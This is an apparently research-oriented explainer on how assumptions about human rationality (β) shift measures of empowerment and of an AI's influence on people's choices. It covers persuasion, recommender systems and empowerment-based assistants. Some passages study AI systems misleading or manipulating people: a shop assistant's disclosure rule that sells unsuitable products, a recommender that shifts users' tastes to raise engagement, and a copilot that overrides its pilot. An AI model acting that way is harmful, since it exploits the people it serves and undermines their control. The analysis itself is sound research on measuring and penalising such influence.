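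Measured power also depends on which goals are included. Heitzig and Potham normally require every state to satisfy at least one possible goal, including the state the person is in now. This adds 1 to the sum, because the person has already attained that goal, and it keeps power from going negative. The menu's power is then 0.32, 0.93, 2.01 and 2.28 bits at β = 0, 1, 3 and 5 (own arithmetic), and the range from random to near-perfect choice shrinks from almost 4 bits to about 2. The table omits this requirement, as do Ruiz-Serra and colleagues. Heitzig and Potham also omit it when they compare their measure with channel capacity.

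Goal-attainment power rises with β only if the person is right about what their actions do. On the renumbered menu, the person gets the intended dish only by accidentally ordering what they think is a different one, so power falls as β rises, from −2 bits at β = 0 to −3.03 at β = 1, −7.06 at β = 3 and −12.48 at β = 5 (own arithmetic). Heitzig and Potham's framework can represent such a person because it separates the success the person expects, which guides their choices, from the success the AI predicts, which enters the power score. Many simulations give the person correct beliefs, and in those a higher β can only look like an improvement.

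### When capacity stops being a lower bound

Heitzig and Potham prove that for a perfectly rational person making a one-step choice, goal-attainment power is at least as large as channel capacity when the possible goals are the individual outcomes and ζ = 1.

To prove this, let Z be the sum, over all outcomes, of the highest probability that any action gives each outcome. A perfectly rational person always uses the best action for their goal, so their power is log₂ Z. For any reference distribution over outcomes, capacity is at most the largest divergence of an action's outcome distribution from that reference. One possible reference gives each outcome its highest probability divided by Z. No action makes any outcome more than Z times as likely as this reference does, so none of the divergences exceeds log₂ Z, and capacity is therefore at most log₂ Z.

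For example, in the kitchen that gets one order in ten wrong, a perfect chooser gets the intended dish 90% of the time. Their power with ζ = 1 is therefore log₂(4 × 0.9) = 1.85 bits, which is above the capacity of 1.37 bits.

The proof assumes that the person always takes the best action, which a Boltzmann-rational person doesn't do. Their chance of reaching each goal is below the maximum, so their power is below log₂ Z, while capacity is unchanged. Heitzig and Potham note that the inequality fails as β decreases, but don't calculate where. In the reliable kitchen, it fails at every finite β. Even with ζ = 1, power is 0, 0.93, 1.80 and 1.97 bits at β = 0, 1, 3 and 5, and it stays below 2 bits at any finite β. The unreliable kitchen has some slack, so the inequality holds until β drops below about 2.3 (own arithmetic).

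When ζ is above 1, the theorem compares power with a reduced capacity, which subtracts (ζ − 1) times the entropy of the outcome given the action. In the reliable kitchen, the action determines the outcome, so this entropy is zero. The reduced capacity is therefore still 2 bits, and the last row of the table is below the first at every β.

Capacity therefore can't serve as a cautious estimate of what people can attain. It can be computed without a model of the person, and if people chose perfectly, their power with ζ = 1 would be at least as high. But for a person with β = 1 on the reliable menu, capacity is more than twice that power.

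An unreliable kitchen also lowers the Boltzmann person's chance of getting the intended dish in two ways. Ordering the right dish now succeeds 90% of the time, and ordering a wrong one brings the right dish about 3% of the time, so the value gap shrinks from 1 to 0.87. The smaller gap makes the person's choices more random. At β = 3 they order the intended dish 82% of the time instead of 87%, and the kitchen's errors reduce their chance of getting it to 74% (own arithmetic). Changes to the environment are therefore hard to separate from changes in β in any measure that assumes a Boltzmann-rational person.

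β is not the only reason that these measures disagree. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues simulated 50,000 random one-step choices, in 1,000 environments of 50 states each, with people who always took the best action for their goal. Capacity averaged 0.585 bits and goal revelation 0.497. The two measures picked the same state as the best in only 57.8% of environments. Goal revelation and a lower bound on it computed from goal-attainment power agreed in 41.8%. These environments contained no useless toggles and no scrambled goals, so they were favourable to agreement.

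### Power for people who can't find the best policy

A different tradition measures power in reward instead of bits. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define the POWER of a state as

(1 − γ)/γ × E[ V*(s) − R(s) ]

Here V*(s) is the optimal value of the state s under a reward function R, and the average is over a distribution of reward functions. R(s) is subtracted because the agent has no control over the state it starts in. The factor in front normalises the discounted sum. Roughly, POWER is how well an optimal agent could expect to do from s before learning its reward function.

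Turner and colleagues see POWER as having an advantage over channel capacity, which requires an arbitrary choice of how many steps to look ahead. In one of their examples, capacity alternates depending on whether that number is odd or even. But POWER as defined also assumes a perfect agent. In their own counterexample, there is a policy under which the reader buys the winning lottery ticket, but nobody would say the reader has the power to win the lottery.

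Their remedy is *suboptimal POWER*, which keeps essentially the same definition but replaces the optimal policy with a function, pol, that takes a reward function and returns the policy the agent would actually follow. In their example, an agent can go left or right in an environment with five possible endings. On the left, half of the actions lead to one ending and half to another. On the right, one action leads to a third ending, one to a fourth, and all the others to a fifth. There are 10^(10^10) actions, so an agent that learns by trial and error will practically never discover the third and fourth endings.

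In the same environment, an agent that knows nothing acts at random and gets the average reward. One that has found the three easy endings gets the best of those three, and one that knows everything gets the best of all five. If each ending's reward is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, suboptimal POWER is 0.50, 0.75 and 0.83 for these three agents (own arithmetic).

A Boltzmann-rational person fits this definition, with pol as the Boltzmann policy. If the reward function is equally likely to favour each dish on the four-option menu, suboptimal POWER is p, which is 0.25, 0.475, 0.87 and 0.98 in the four columns of the table. Goal-attainment power is then 2 + 2 log₂ p, so the two measures always rank people in the same order on this menu. However, POWER rises less from β = 0 to β = 1 (0.23) than from β = 1 to β = 3 (0.39), while goal-attainment power rises more over the first interval (1.85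 bits) than the second (1.74 bits) (own arithmetic).

Turner and colleagues' agents match a Boltzmann-rational person only imperfectly, because the agents fail through ignorance and the person doesn't. In the lottery-like environment, this difference has little effect. A Boltzmann-rational person there would need a β of about 23 billion to pick the one right action half the time (own arithmetic).

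A smaller version shows something more troubling than a change in level. Let there be 100 actions in each room, arranged in the same way, and let the person be equally likely to want each of the five endings. Their chance of getting what they want is (own arithmetic):

| β | Left room, two easy endings | Right room, one easy and two hard endings |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 38% | 27% |
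| 5 | 40% | 44% |

The left room gives more power to a person with β = 3, and the right room gives more to a person with β = 5, with the crossing point at β = 4.6. With goal-attainment power (ζ = 2), the order reverses twice. The left room scores higher when β is between about 0.85 and 5.4, and the right room scores higher outside that range. An error in β can therefore change which of two situations a researcher reports as more empowering, as well as shift the scores. Channel capacity, by contrast, is 1 bit in the left room and 1.58 bits in the right room at every β.

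### Many choices in a row

Most of the things people want take more than one correct choice. Consider a form with twenty yes-or-no questions that is valid only if every answer is right. Suppose the value gap is 1 at each question, whatever has happened before. The person then gets each answer right with probability 1/(1 + e^−β) and completes the form correctly with that probability to the twentieth power. At β = 3 they get 95.3% of answers right, which sounds competent, but they complete the form correctly only 38% of the time. At β = 5 they get 99.3% right and succeed 87% of the time (own arithmetic):

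| | β = 0 | β = 1 | β = 3 | β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All twenty answers right | 0.0001% | 0.19% | 38% | 87% |
| Channel capacity (bits) | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Effective empowerment, one fixed goal (bits) | 20 | 16.8 | 5.5 | 1.2 |
| Goal-attainment power (bits) | −20 | 1.9 | 17.2 | 19.6 |

The last row treats each of the 1,048,576 ways to fill in the form as a possible goal. At β = 3, the person has 17.2 of a maximum 20 bits of power, yet fails more often than not. At β = 1, they succeed about once in 500 attempts but still have 1.9 bits, nearly as much as someone who can reliably choose among four dishes. Goal-attainment power is computed from a sum over all goals, so a huge number of goals can make up for a tiny chance of reaching each one. Squaring the probabilities reduces this effect but leaves much of it. Researchers who report power over long tasks should also report the success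 rate.

Heitzig and Potham require power to add up across independent tasks, so each question on the form contributes 1 + 2 log₂ q bits, where q is the probability of a right answer. This contribution is positive if q is above 0.71, which corresponds to a β of about 0.88. Each extra question therefore raises the person's measured power if the assumed β is above that value and lowers it if β is below, so the sign of the score for a long task depends on the assumed β (own arithmetic).

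Holding the gap at 1 overstates the success rate. If the form is worth 1 when complete and correct, and nothing otherwise, the gap at the first question is 1 only for a person who expects to answer the other nineteen perfectly. A person who expects to keep making Boltzmann errors has less to lose from an early mistake, because they might fail anyway, so they take less care. This lowers the success rate from 87% to 82% at β = 5. At β = 3 it lowers it from 38% to 0.08%, because the person has almost no reason to get the first answers right and chooses nearly at random. Discounting also shrinks the early gaps. With γ = 0.9, even a person who expects to answer perfectly from then on succeeds only 0.35% of the time at β = 3 (own arithmetic). Raising β from 3 to 5 can therefore turn near-certain failure into likely success, even though the two values look almost equally reliable at any single step.

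Errors compound like this only if they are final. If the form flagged each wrong answer and let the person try again, someone who got 95.3% of answers right would finish in 21 attempts on average instead of 20. Extra steps can even make the intended outcome more likely. Heitzig and Potham describe an AI that acts on an order only after the person has confirmed it a set number of times, and starts again if any answer disagrees. With a 10% error rate and no confirmation, the AI carries out the intended order 90% of the time. With one confirmation, a wrong order goes through only if the person makes the same mistake twice in a row, and the intended order eventually goes through 98.8% of the time (own calculation, ignoring any loss from delay).

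## How the AI's measured influence on choices changes with β

In the two-option example at the start, the same AI shifted the probability of the choice by 5 percentage points at β = 0.1 and by nearly 99 at β = 5. But measured influence doesn't always grow with β. If the AI had narrowed the gap between the options without reversing it, its measured influence would have risen with β and then fallen almost to zero.

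### Small changes to the value gap

Suppose option A is worth g more to a person than option B, so they choose A with probability p = 1 / (1 + e^(−βg)). An AI can change g, for example by making B cheaper or A slower. Differentiating p with respect to g gives

dp/dg = β × e^(−βg) / (1 + e^(−βg))² = β × p × (1 − p)

because 1 − p equals e^(−βg) / (1 + e^(−βg)). This is the change in probability per unit of gap, for a small change.

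The factor β reflects how strongly the person responds to value, while p(1 − p) is largest when the person is undecided. If the gap is 1, the formula gives 0.025 at β = 0.1, 0.197 at β = 1, 0.033 at β = 5 and 0.0005 at β = 10 (own arithmetic). The result is small near β = 0 because the person hardly responds to value, and small at high β because they are so sure to choose A that a slightly better B makes almost no difference.

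For a given gap, the influence peaks where x × p × (1 − p) is largest, with x = β × gap. This happens when x(2p − 1) = 1, which gives x ≈ 1.54 and p ≈ 0.82. So a small change has the most influence on someone who already picks the better option about 82% of the time. The peak is at β ≈ 1.54 for a gap of 1 and at β ≈ 15.4 for a gap of 0.1. If the gap is zero, there is no peak, because the effect per unit change in the gap is β/4, which keeps growing with β (own arithmetic).

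### Three interventions

Economists call β × p × (1 − p) a marginal effect. Glasgow (2022) describes it as one of three common ways to interpret choice models, along with odds ratios and first differences. A first difference is the change in probability between two specified situations, which makes it more suitable when the AI changes the gap by a lot. The table gives first differences for three interventions, in percentage points (own arithmetic):

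| What the AI does to the gap | β = 0.1 | β = 1 | β = 2 | β = 5 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrows it from 1 to 0.5 | 1 | 11 | 15 | 7 | 0.7 |
| Reverses it from 1 to −0.5 | 4 | 35 | 61 | 92 | 99 |
| Reverses it from 0.1 to −0.1 | 0.5 | 5 | 10 | 24 | 46 |

At β = 1, narrowing the large gap has about twice as much influence as reversing the tiny one, but at β = 10, reversing the tiny gap has about 70 times as much influence. The order changes at β ≈ 2.8. A researcher deciding which of these AI behaviours to worry about would therefore reach opposite conclusions at these two plausible values of β.

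When β is small, the shift in choice probability is roughly β/4 times the change in the gap between the two options' values, so the ranking depends on how much the AI changes that gap. When β is large, the ranking depends on whether the AI changes which option is best. Narrowing the gap then has almost no effect, closing it shifts the probability by about 50 percentage points, and reversing it shifts the probability by nearly 100.

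Some rankings hold at every positive β. Reversing the gap from 1 to −0.5 always has more influence than either of the other interventions, because it moves the gap through every value they do and more. If two interventions leave the same option on top, the one that changes the gap more and keeps it closer to zero throughout always has more influence. Neither condition ranks narrowing the large gap against reversing the tiny one, because the first makes the bigger change and the second acts on the closer decision.

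In a two-option choice, the direction of the effect is also the same at every positive β. Making A better relative to the other option always raises the probability of A, though the size of the increase depends on β. With more than two options, the direction is still the same at every positive β if the AI changes the value of only one option.

If the AI changes several values at once, β can determine whether it makes a choice more or less likely. Suppose a diner values the fish at 1 and the soup and salad at 0. An AI's descriptions lower the soup's value to −2 and raise the salad's to 0.5. At β = 1, the diner's probability of ordering the fish rises from 58% to 60%, because the diner is now less likely to order the soup by mistake. At β = 3, it falls from 91% to 82%, because the diner would rarely have ordered the soup anyway and the salad is now closer in value to the fish. The effect switches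 from an increase to a decrease at β ≈ 1.3 (own arithmetic).

### Influence measured in odds and in bits

The ranking reversal disappears if the researcher reports odds ratios. Changing the gap by Δ multiplies the odds of choosing A by e^(β × Δ), whatever the gap was before. The logarithm of the odds ratio is therefore β × Δ, so the intervention that changes the gap most ranks first at every β.

The drawback is that a huge change in the odds may hardly affect what the person does. At β = 10, narrowing the gap from 1 to 0.5 divides the odds of choosing A by 148, but the probability of choosing A only falls from 99.995% to 99.3% (own arithmetic).

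Log-odds are more useful for comparing two influences on the same person, because β multiplies both and cancels when one is divided by the other. In *One AI Signal, Many Human Judgments*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fitted a model to data from people who judged whether news stories were true after seeing an AI's verdict and other users' judgments. The average user gave the AI's verdict as much weight as three to six peer judgments, but less than their own impression. Rescaling β overall would leave those ratios unchanged. But we can't tell from the ratios how often the AI changed anyone's mind, because that also depends on how close the decisions were.

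A third approach measures influence in bits. Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, rewarded artificial agents for influencing each other. To score an action, they calculate the other agent's choice probabilities after that action, and compare them with the average over actions the influencer could have taken instead. The score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions, a measure of how far apart they are. Averaged over the influencer's actions, this equals the mutual information between what the influencer does and what the other agent does. (Their formula also contains a β, but it is the weight on the influence reward and has nothing to do with rationality.)

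Applied to two of the interventions, with the AI equally likely to intervene or to leave the gap alone, mutual information gives (own arithmetic):

| β | Narrowing 1 to 0.5 | Reversing 0.1 to −0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.010 bits | 0.002 bits |
| 3 | 0.034 bits | 0.016 bits |
| 5 | 0.025 bits | 0.044 bits |
| 10 | 0.003 bits | 0.160 bits |

Measured in bits, the ranking still reverses, but at β ≈ 4.2 instead of 2.8. At β = 3, reversing the tiny gap has more influence than the intervention on the large gap in percentage points (14.9 against 13.5), but less than half as much in bits. A shift of a given size carries more information when the person is nearly certain, because rare choices are more revealing, and this favours the intervention on the large gap. Jaques and colleagues found that their influence reward worked about equally well when training agents with other divergences, but this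 doesn't imply that different measures will rank individual interventions the same way.

Mutual information also depends on how often the AI intervenes. At β = 5, changing the gap from 1 to −0.5 gives 0.77 bits if the AI does it half the time and 0.06 bits if it does it 1% of the time (own arithmetic), although the person is equally easy to sway in both cases. An AI that could overturn someone's decision but seldom does so therefore gets a low score, much as a person who always orders the same dish has low effective empowerment. First differences avoid this problem because they compare the two actions directly.

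### Perfect choosers and people who react to each other

All of these measures depend on what the person would do if the AI acted differently, which a correlation can't reveal. If an AI predicts what someone is about to choose and then recommends it, the choice will usually match the recommendation even though the AI had no influence on it. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) studies a formal version of this what-if question. A causal game is a diagram of several agents' decisions and what affects them, and an intervention fixes a variable's value regardless of what would normally determine it. To measure influence, a researcher can fix the AI's action at one value, then at another, and compare the person's choices.

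The usual way to solve a causal game is to find a Nash equilibrium, in which every agent's policy is a best response to the others'. This corresponds to infinite β. The AI then has no influence if it only narrows the gap between two options' values, but reversing even a small gap shifts the choice probability by 100 percentage points.

In Lu and colleagues' theoretical model, the AI's influence can change abruptly. They first assume perfectly rational users, each with a private impression of a news story that is correct with probability q. The first user follows the AI regardless of their own impression if the AI's accuracy is at least q, and otherwise ignores it and goes with their own impression. With q = 0.7, the AI's influence on the first user therefore jumps from 0 to 100 points when its accuracy reaches 70%.

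A Boltzmann-rational user responds more gradually. If a correct judgment is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, at β = 3 an AI with 65% accuracy shifts the first user's judgment by 28 points and one with 80% accuracy by 61 (own arithmetic). Under a perfect-chooser model, the weaker AI's measured influence would be zero and the stronger one's would be too high.

Later users see the AI's verdict alongside earlier users' judgments, which that verdict has already influenced, so they may mistake repeated agreement with the AI for independent evidence. Measuring the AI's influence on isolated individuals leaves out this effect.

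When people react to each other, the marginal effect changes. *Value of information in noncooperative games* (2014) shows how to calculate it in a quantal response equilibrium, where every player follows the Boltzmann rule and accounts for the others' errors.

For example, two friends might each choose between two equally good restaurants, and each gains 0.5 if they end up in the same one. If an AI makes one restaurant slightly better for both, each friend becomes more likely to go there, which gives the other another reason to choose it. This feedback raises the effect on each friend's choice probability from the usual β/4 per unit of value to (β/4) / (1 − β/4), which is a third larger at β = 1 and twice as large at β = 2. The effect grows without limit as β approaches 4. Above 4 there are two stable patterns, one favouring each restaurant, so a slight push can decide which one the friends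 settle into (own arithmetic). A simulation of one friend alone would show neither the larger effect nor the two stable patterns.

### Influence on choices and influence on outcomes

An AI can also act on the options themselves by visibly removing one. The Boltzmann rule then divides the removed option's probability among the remaining options in proportion to their existing probabilities, so the amount that moves equals the removed option's original share. On the four-option menu, removing the intended dish moves 25, 48, 87 and 98 percentage points at β = 0, 1, 3 and 5. Removing one of the unwanted dishes moves 25, 17, 4 and 0.7 points (own arithmetic).

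Changing an option's value doesn't influence a person who chooses at random, but removing the option does. The influence of removing it rises or falls with β depending on whether the person wanted the option.

An AI's influence is harder to measure when it adds options, because the Boltzmann model counts near-duplicates as separate options (the red-bus/blue-bus problem). In an example from Pitis, paraphrases of one reply receive about 91% of the probability and a distinct reply only 9%. Suppose a list contains two equally good replies and an AI adds nine paraphrases of the first. The second reply's probability would fall from 50% to about 9%, so the AI would appear to have shifted 41 points of probability away from it at every β (own arithmetic). A nested model reduces this error by grouping similar options so that they take probability mainly from each other.

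The examples so far assume that the person notices the change. Suppose instead that the kitchen's AI stops preparing the intended dish but leaves it on the menu. The diner orders as before, so the AI has no influence on the choice at any β. But at β = 3, the probability that the diner gets the dish drops from 87% to zero. An AI can also influence a choice without changing the outcome. For example, it might persuade someone to leave through a different door when both lead to the same corridor, which could shift the probability of choosing that door by 99 percentage points.

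A measure based on actions, such as that of Jaques and colleagues, would count the door as influence but not the unavailable dish. *Situation-Dependent Causal Influence-Based Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) instead measures an agent's influence on another agent's next state. This measure would count the unavailable dish if the state includes what the diner has been served, but would not count the door if the state records only that the person is in the corridor. Influence on outcomes is often more relevant to whether an AI leaves people in control, but persuasion and manipulation affect choices first.

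*Influence-Based Reinforcement Learning for Intrinsically-Motivated Agents* (2021) instead measures influence on values, scoring an agent by how much its behaviour changes the long-run values that other agents' actions have for them. In a single choice with fixed payoffs, this kind of measure doesn't depend on β, because the AI changes the payoffs by the same amount however well the person chooses among them. But it also counts changes that don't affect any decision, so raising both payoffs by 1 would produce a large score without changing the person's choice.

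### Persuading a person who makes errors

An AI that controls what a person knows can influence their choices without changing their options. Economists study this as *Bayesian persuasion*. A sender commits in advance to a rule for what it will reveal, and a receiver who knows the rule updates their beliefs and then acts. *Rationality-Robust Information Design* (Feng, Ho and Tang, 2022) analyses the case where the receiver chooses between two actions by the Boltzmann rule, using the expected value of each.

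Suppose an AI shop assistant wants to sell a product whether or not it suits the customer. There is a 30% chance that it does, in which case buying is worth 1 more to the customer than not buying, and a 70% chance that it doesn't, in which case buying is worth 1 less. The AI can stay silent, always tell the truth, or choose the disclosure rule that sells the most. The probability of a sale is (own arithmetic):

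| β | Silence | Full honesty | Best rule for the seller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.1% | 40.8% | 41.0% |
| 5 | 11.9% | 30.3% | 38.2% |
| 10 | 1.8% | 30.0% | 44.4% |
| Infinite | 0% | 30% | 60% |

At β = 1, the AI sells to 41% of customers, but its influence compared with staying silent is less than 1 point, because most of those sales are customers' own mistakes. Its influence rises to 26 points at β = 5, 43 at β = 10 and 60 for a perfect chooser. A high compliance rate is therefore poor evidence of influence when the assumed β is low.

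Under the best rule, the AI recommends the product whenever it suits the customer and sometimes when it doesn't, and otherwise says that it is unsuitable. Feng and colleagues call this *censorship* and prove that, at every β, some rule of this form is best if the sender cares only about what the receiver does. They also prove that the sender should reveal more to a less rational receiver. In the shop, the AI recommends 43% of unsuitable products to a perfect chooser, 21% to a customer with β = 5 and 15% to one with β = 1 (own arithmetic).

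A perfect chooser who breaks ties in the seller's favour will buy if the recommendation gives the product a 50% chance of suiting them. A Boltzmann-rational customer buys only half the time at that point, so the recommendation has to be more trustworthy to work well. In this example, if the AI uses the rule designed for perfect choosers on a customer with any finite β, it sells exactly as often as it would by telling the truth (own arithmetic).

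Feng and colleagues show that, when the sender cares only about the receiver's action, the censorship rule designed for perfect choosers always achieves at least half of what the best rule would. They conclude that knowing β is unimportant "up to a two factor". This helps a sender choose a rule, but a researcher measuring influence still needs to know β. The guarantee compares two disclosure rules at the same β, whereas the AI's influence changes by a factor of almost 50 between β = 1 and β = 10.

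The guarantee also disappears if the sender's gain depends on the state as well as on the action. Feng and colleagues construct a case in which the receiver loses 1 by acting in the first state and 2 by acting in the second, and the sender gains only when the receiver acts in the second. The sender does best by making the second state look like the first, but mixing in too many cases of the second state makes the receiver less likely to act, and the right proportion depends heavily on β. No single disclosure rule stays within any fixed factor of the best one at every β. At β = 100, a rule designed for β = 10 does about 2,300 times worse than the best rule, but even the best rule succeeds with a probability below 10^−40 (own arithmetic), so the result has little practical meaning at values this high. Feng and colleagues also show that, in problems with two states and a sufficiently high β,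 knowing β to within a factor of K is enough to guarantee a result within a factor proportional to K of the best.

Jaques and colleagues suggest that influence through messages should benefit the listener, who can ignore messages that don't help. The shop is a counterexample of sorts. The best rule for the seller shifts a perfect chooser's decision by 60 points, but half of the products the chooser buys don't suit them, so on average the chooser gains nothing compared with getting no message.

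Accurate information can harm a Boltzmann-rational person. Suppose β = 5 and option A is better than B by either 0.6 or 1, with equal probability. Someone who knows only the average, 0.8, picks A 98.2% of the time. If an AI tells them the true figure, they pick A 95.3% of the time when the gap is 0.6 and 99.3% when it is 1, and their average gain falls from 0.786 to 0.782 (own arithmetic). A is better either way, but the information makes them choose B by mistake more often when the gap is small. The problem is more general in games between several people. *Value of information in noncooperative games* proves that in practically every game, some small change to what a player can observe has negative value for that player.

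An imperfect receiver can also be modeled without noise. In *Computational Aspects of Bayesian Persuasion under Approximate Best Response*, Yang and Zhang (2024) allow the receiver to take any action whose value is within a set tolerance of the best, without specifying how likely each action is. With a tolerance of 0.3, narrowing the gap between two options from 1 to 0.5 has no influence, while reversing it from 1 to −0.5 shifts the choice by 100 points. When the gap goes from 0.1 to −0.1, both options are acceptable before and after, so the model doesn't predict the size or direction of the effect (own arithmetic). The Boltzmann rule's estimate of 46 points for this last change at β = 10 therefore depends on the assumption that people respond reliably to small differences in value.

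### When the AI changes β or the person's tastes

An AI can also change how carefully a person chooses. If a distracting interface lowers β from 3 to 1, a person facing a value gap of 1 picks the better option 73% of the time instead of 95%, even though the options and what the person wants are the same (own arithmetic). A researcher who holds β fixed would wrongly infer that the AI had changed the value gap.

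Experiments can try to separate an AI's effect on people's reasoning from a change in noise. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) models people's decisions in a version of Newcomb's problem, where they choose one box or two and a prediction of their choice affects the payoff. One parameter in the model plays the role of β. Another represents how closely people connect the action they anticipate with the one they take, and the paper estimates it separately for an AI condition and a random condition.

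In one recommender simulation, the AI influences people only because β varies. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) represents a user's taste as a direction on a circle. Each item is also a direction, and items closer to the user's taste produce more engagement. Users choose items by the Boltzmann rule, with a β that depends on their taste. β has a peak of 1 at 80 degrees and another of 4 at 270 degrees, and most users start near 130 degrees.

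If every kind of item is equally common in the feed, average engagement per choice is 0.45 for a user with β = 1 and 0.86 for a user with β = 4, where 1 is a perfect match (own arithmetic). A recommender that maximises engagement can therefore benefit from moving users towards 270 degrees, where they choose more consistently.

The feed can change users' tastes because users expect future feeds to resemble the present one and tend to adopt tastes that those feeds would satisfy. They choose their new tastes by a second Boltzmann rule with its own β, so even in this model more than one β must be set correctly.

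Users' tastes drifted mostly towards 80 degrees when the feed showed items at random. A recommender trained by reinforcement learning to maximise long-term engagement drove them towards 270 degrees. Its total engagement was 7.49, compared with 5.71 for a recommender that considered only the next choice. But judged by users' initial tastes, the items they chose scored −0.08 under the long-term recommender and 1.99 under the short-term one.

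Carroll and colleagues then penalised the long-term recommender for leading users to items they wouldn't have liked with their original tastes or with the tastes they would have developed under the random feed. Engagement fell to 5.28, while the score by original tastes rose to 6.21.

Carroll and colleagues chose the two peaks in β to create an incentive for manipulation, so we can't use the simulation to estimate how common such incentives are. But it shows that an AI can have a large influence on people's tastes while every individual choice still looks like an ordinary response to the feed. A first difference that holds tastes and β fixed would miss most of this influence.

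Some influence goes undetected at every β because it depends on how people learn. *From choice architecture to choice engineering* announced a competition to find the reward schedule that would most strongly bias people towards one of two options over 100 choices. Each option had to carry exactly 25 rewards, so competitors could vary only the timing. *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* describes the contest, in which 3,521 people took part, and one of the entries. That entry gave rewards in a regular pattern on the favoured option and interrupted the pattern whenever the person chose the other. A simulated person who valued each option by its total number of rewards would value both equally, and so would choose each half the time whatever β the researcher assumed.

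## Assistants trained to raise empowerment without inferring rewards

An assistant that doesn't infer what a person wants must still estimate how much control the person has, and that estimate has to be based on real or imagined behaviour. Two methods shaped this line of work. Assistance via Empowerment (AvE, 2020) uses imagined random actions, while Empowerment via Successor Representations (ESR, 2024) learns from the person's actual behaviour. Since 2025, researchers have extended this work to language models and to bystanders whom the assistant doesn't serve, but the newer methods keep the older ones' assumptions about β.

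### AvE: scoring a person by random actions

Du and colleagues add a bonus to the assistant's ordinary reward:

reward = task reward + c × empowerment of the person

The task reward covers things that don't depend on the person's goal, such as avoiding collisions, and c sets the weight of the bonus. To compute the bonus, the assistant runs many rollouts, which are short simulations of random actions from the current state, and measures how varied their end states are. In a small world, Du and colleagues run 1,000 rollouts and take the logarithm of the number of distinct end states. In a continuous world, almost no two end states are identical, so they use the variance instead.

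Random actions correspond to β = 0, but acting randomly doesn't lower the count, which includes every distinct end state that the rollouts reach. The count also doesn't depend on the person's actual policy. If actions have predictable results, then with enough rollouts it approaches channel capacity, which is the same at every β.

The number of rollouts has some of the same effect on the estimate that β has elsewhere. Of the two rooms with 100 actions each, the left has two easy endings and the right has one easy ending and two hard ones. With 1,000 rollouts, the count almost always includes every ending, so the right room scores higher. With 10 rollouts, it misses both hard endings 82% of the time, and the right room then scores zero (own arithmetic). An assistant with few rollouts would therefore suit a person with β = 3, who does better in the left room, while one with many would suit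 a person with β = 5, who does better in the right. However, researchers choose the number of rollouts based on computing time, not to match a person's β.

The variance version has a different weakness, which is that random noise can raise the score. If gusts of wind scatter a vehicle across a field whatever its pilot does, the end states vary widely even though the pilot has no control over them. Du and colleagues acknowledge that their variance score assumes that noise is equally strong everywhere. They tested the score on a pendulum whose empowerment was already known, and both measures peaked with the pendulum upright.

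### AvE against goal inference on a grid

The first experiment is the one in which heavy blocks trap a simulated person on a grid. The assistant, which can push blocks into adjacent open spaces, sees the person and the blocks but not the goal. Du and colleagues compared AvE with an assistant that keeps a probability for each candidate goal and updates it as the person moves. They ran 100 trials with random goals and stopped any trial after 1,000 steps. The table gives success rates, with the average number of steps in successful trials in brackets:

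| Assistant | Person trapped in a corner | Person trapped in the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Goal inference, two candidates, true goal among them | 100% (4.35) | 100% (2.57) |
| Goal inference, two candidates, true goal missing | 92% (4.51) | 55% (3.3) |
| Goal inference, every space a candidate | 90% (4.35) | 50% (2.27) |
| AvE, counting end states | 100% (5.24) | 100% (4.8) |
| AvE, variance of end states | 99% (8.79) | 100% (6.71) |
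| Assistant that knows the goal | 100% (4.1) | 100% (1.91) |

Goal inference works better when the list of goals is short and correct. AvE is slower but almost never fails. The step counts leave out failed trials, which makes goal inference look better than it is. If each failure counted as 1,000 steps, the 2.27 in the third row would become about 500 (own arithmetic).

The simulated person moves greedily towards the goal, as someone with a nearly infinite β would. This probably makes goal inference look worse than it would with a noisier person. Goal inference failed when the person waited forever beside a block on the goal. Someone with a lower β would sometimes wander off, and the assistant might then revise its guess. AvE doesn't need the person to wander, because its score doesn't depend on what the person does.

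### Lunar Lander with four kinds of error

The second experiment uses Lunar Lander, a video game in which a player fires thrusters to land a craft between two flags. A copilot program sees the player's last 20 inputs but not the landing site, and it overrides an input only when it rates that input clearly worse than the best alternative. The copilot's training reward depends on landing at the right site, which encourages it to infer the goal indirectly. The empowerment bonus, computed from the variance of 10 rollouts, is added to that reward. The experiment therefore tests adding empowerment to ordinary training more directly than it tests doing without the person's reward.

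Du and colleagues first trained a good pilot, which landed 58.2% of the time, and then spoiled it in four ways. These are the best landing rates for each simulated pilot:

| Pilot | Fault | Alone | Copilot without bonus | Copilot with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laggy | Repeats its last action with probability 0.85 | 11.9% | 38.4% | 37.3% |
| Noop | Does nothing | 0% | 5.9% | 9.7% |
| Sensor | Steers left and right but never fires the main thruster | 0% | 2.8% | 10.8% |
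| Noisy | Takes a wrong action with probability 0.3 | 11.6% | 8.5% | 30.7% |

The bonus had no real effect on the Laggy pilot but more than tripled the Noisy pilot's landing rate. Since the bonus is the same for every pilot, the difference must come from how each pilot's errors interact with the steadier flight that the bonus encourages.

None of these pilots is Boltzmann-rational, though the Noisy pilot comes closest. With six possible actions, one worth 1 and the others 0, its 30% error rate corresponds to β ≈ 2.5 (own arithmetic). But a Boltzmann-rational pilot would make fewer mistakes when more was at stake, and the Noisy pilot errs just as often in the last second before touchdown as it does earlier. No β describes the Laggy pilot, whose errors come in runs. The benefit ranged from none to large across the pilots, and the type of error probably mattered at least as much here as the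 amount would have. An experiment that varies only β could miss this effect.

Du and colleagues then recruited 20 people. Each practised for 25 games and played 50 with each copilot, without knowing how the copilots differed. They landed 33% of the time with the bonus and 17% without it, a highly significant difference. They also agreed more strongly with the bonus that the copilot made parts of the task easier (6.4 against 5.55 on a seven-point scale).

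The players' sense of control is harder to interpret. They rated it 4.7 with the bonus and 3.6 without, but the difference was not significant after correction for the number of questions. Some said that the copilot steadied the craft but reduced their left and right steering. When Du and colleagues raised the weight c too far, the copilot overrode the player and hovered. This makes sense because the variance measures how widely the *craft* could move from its present state, regardless of who is steering. A copilot can therefore earn the bonus by keeping the craft manoeuvrable and ignoring the person.

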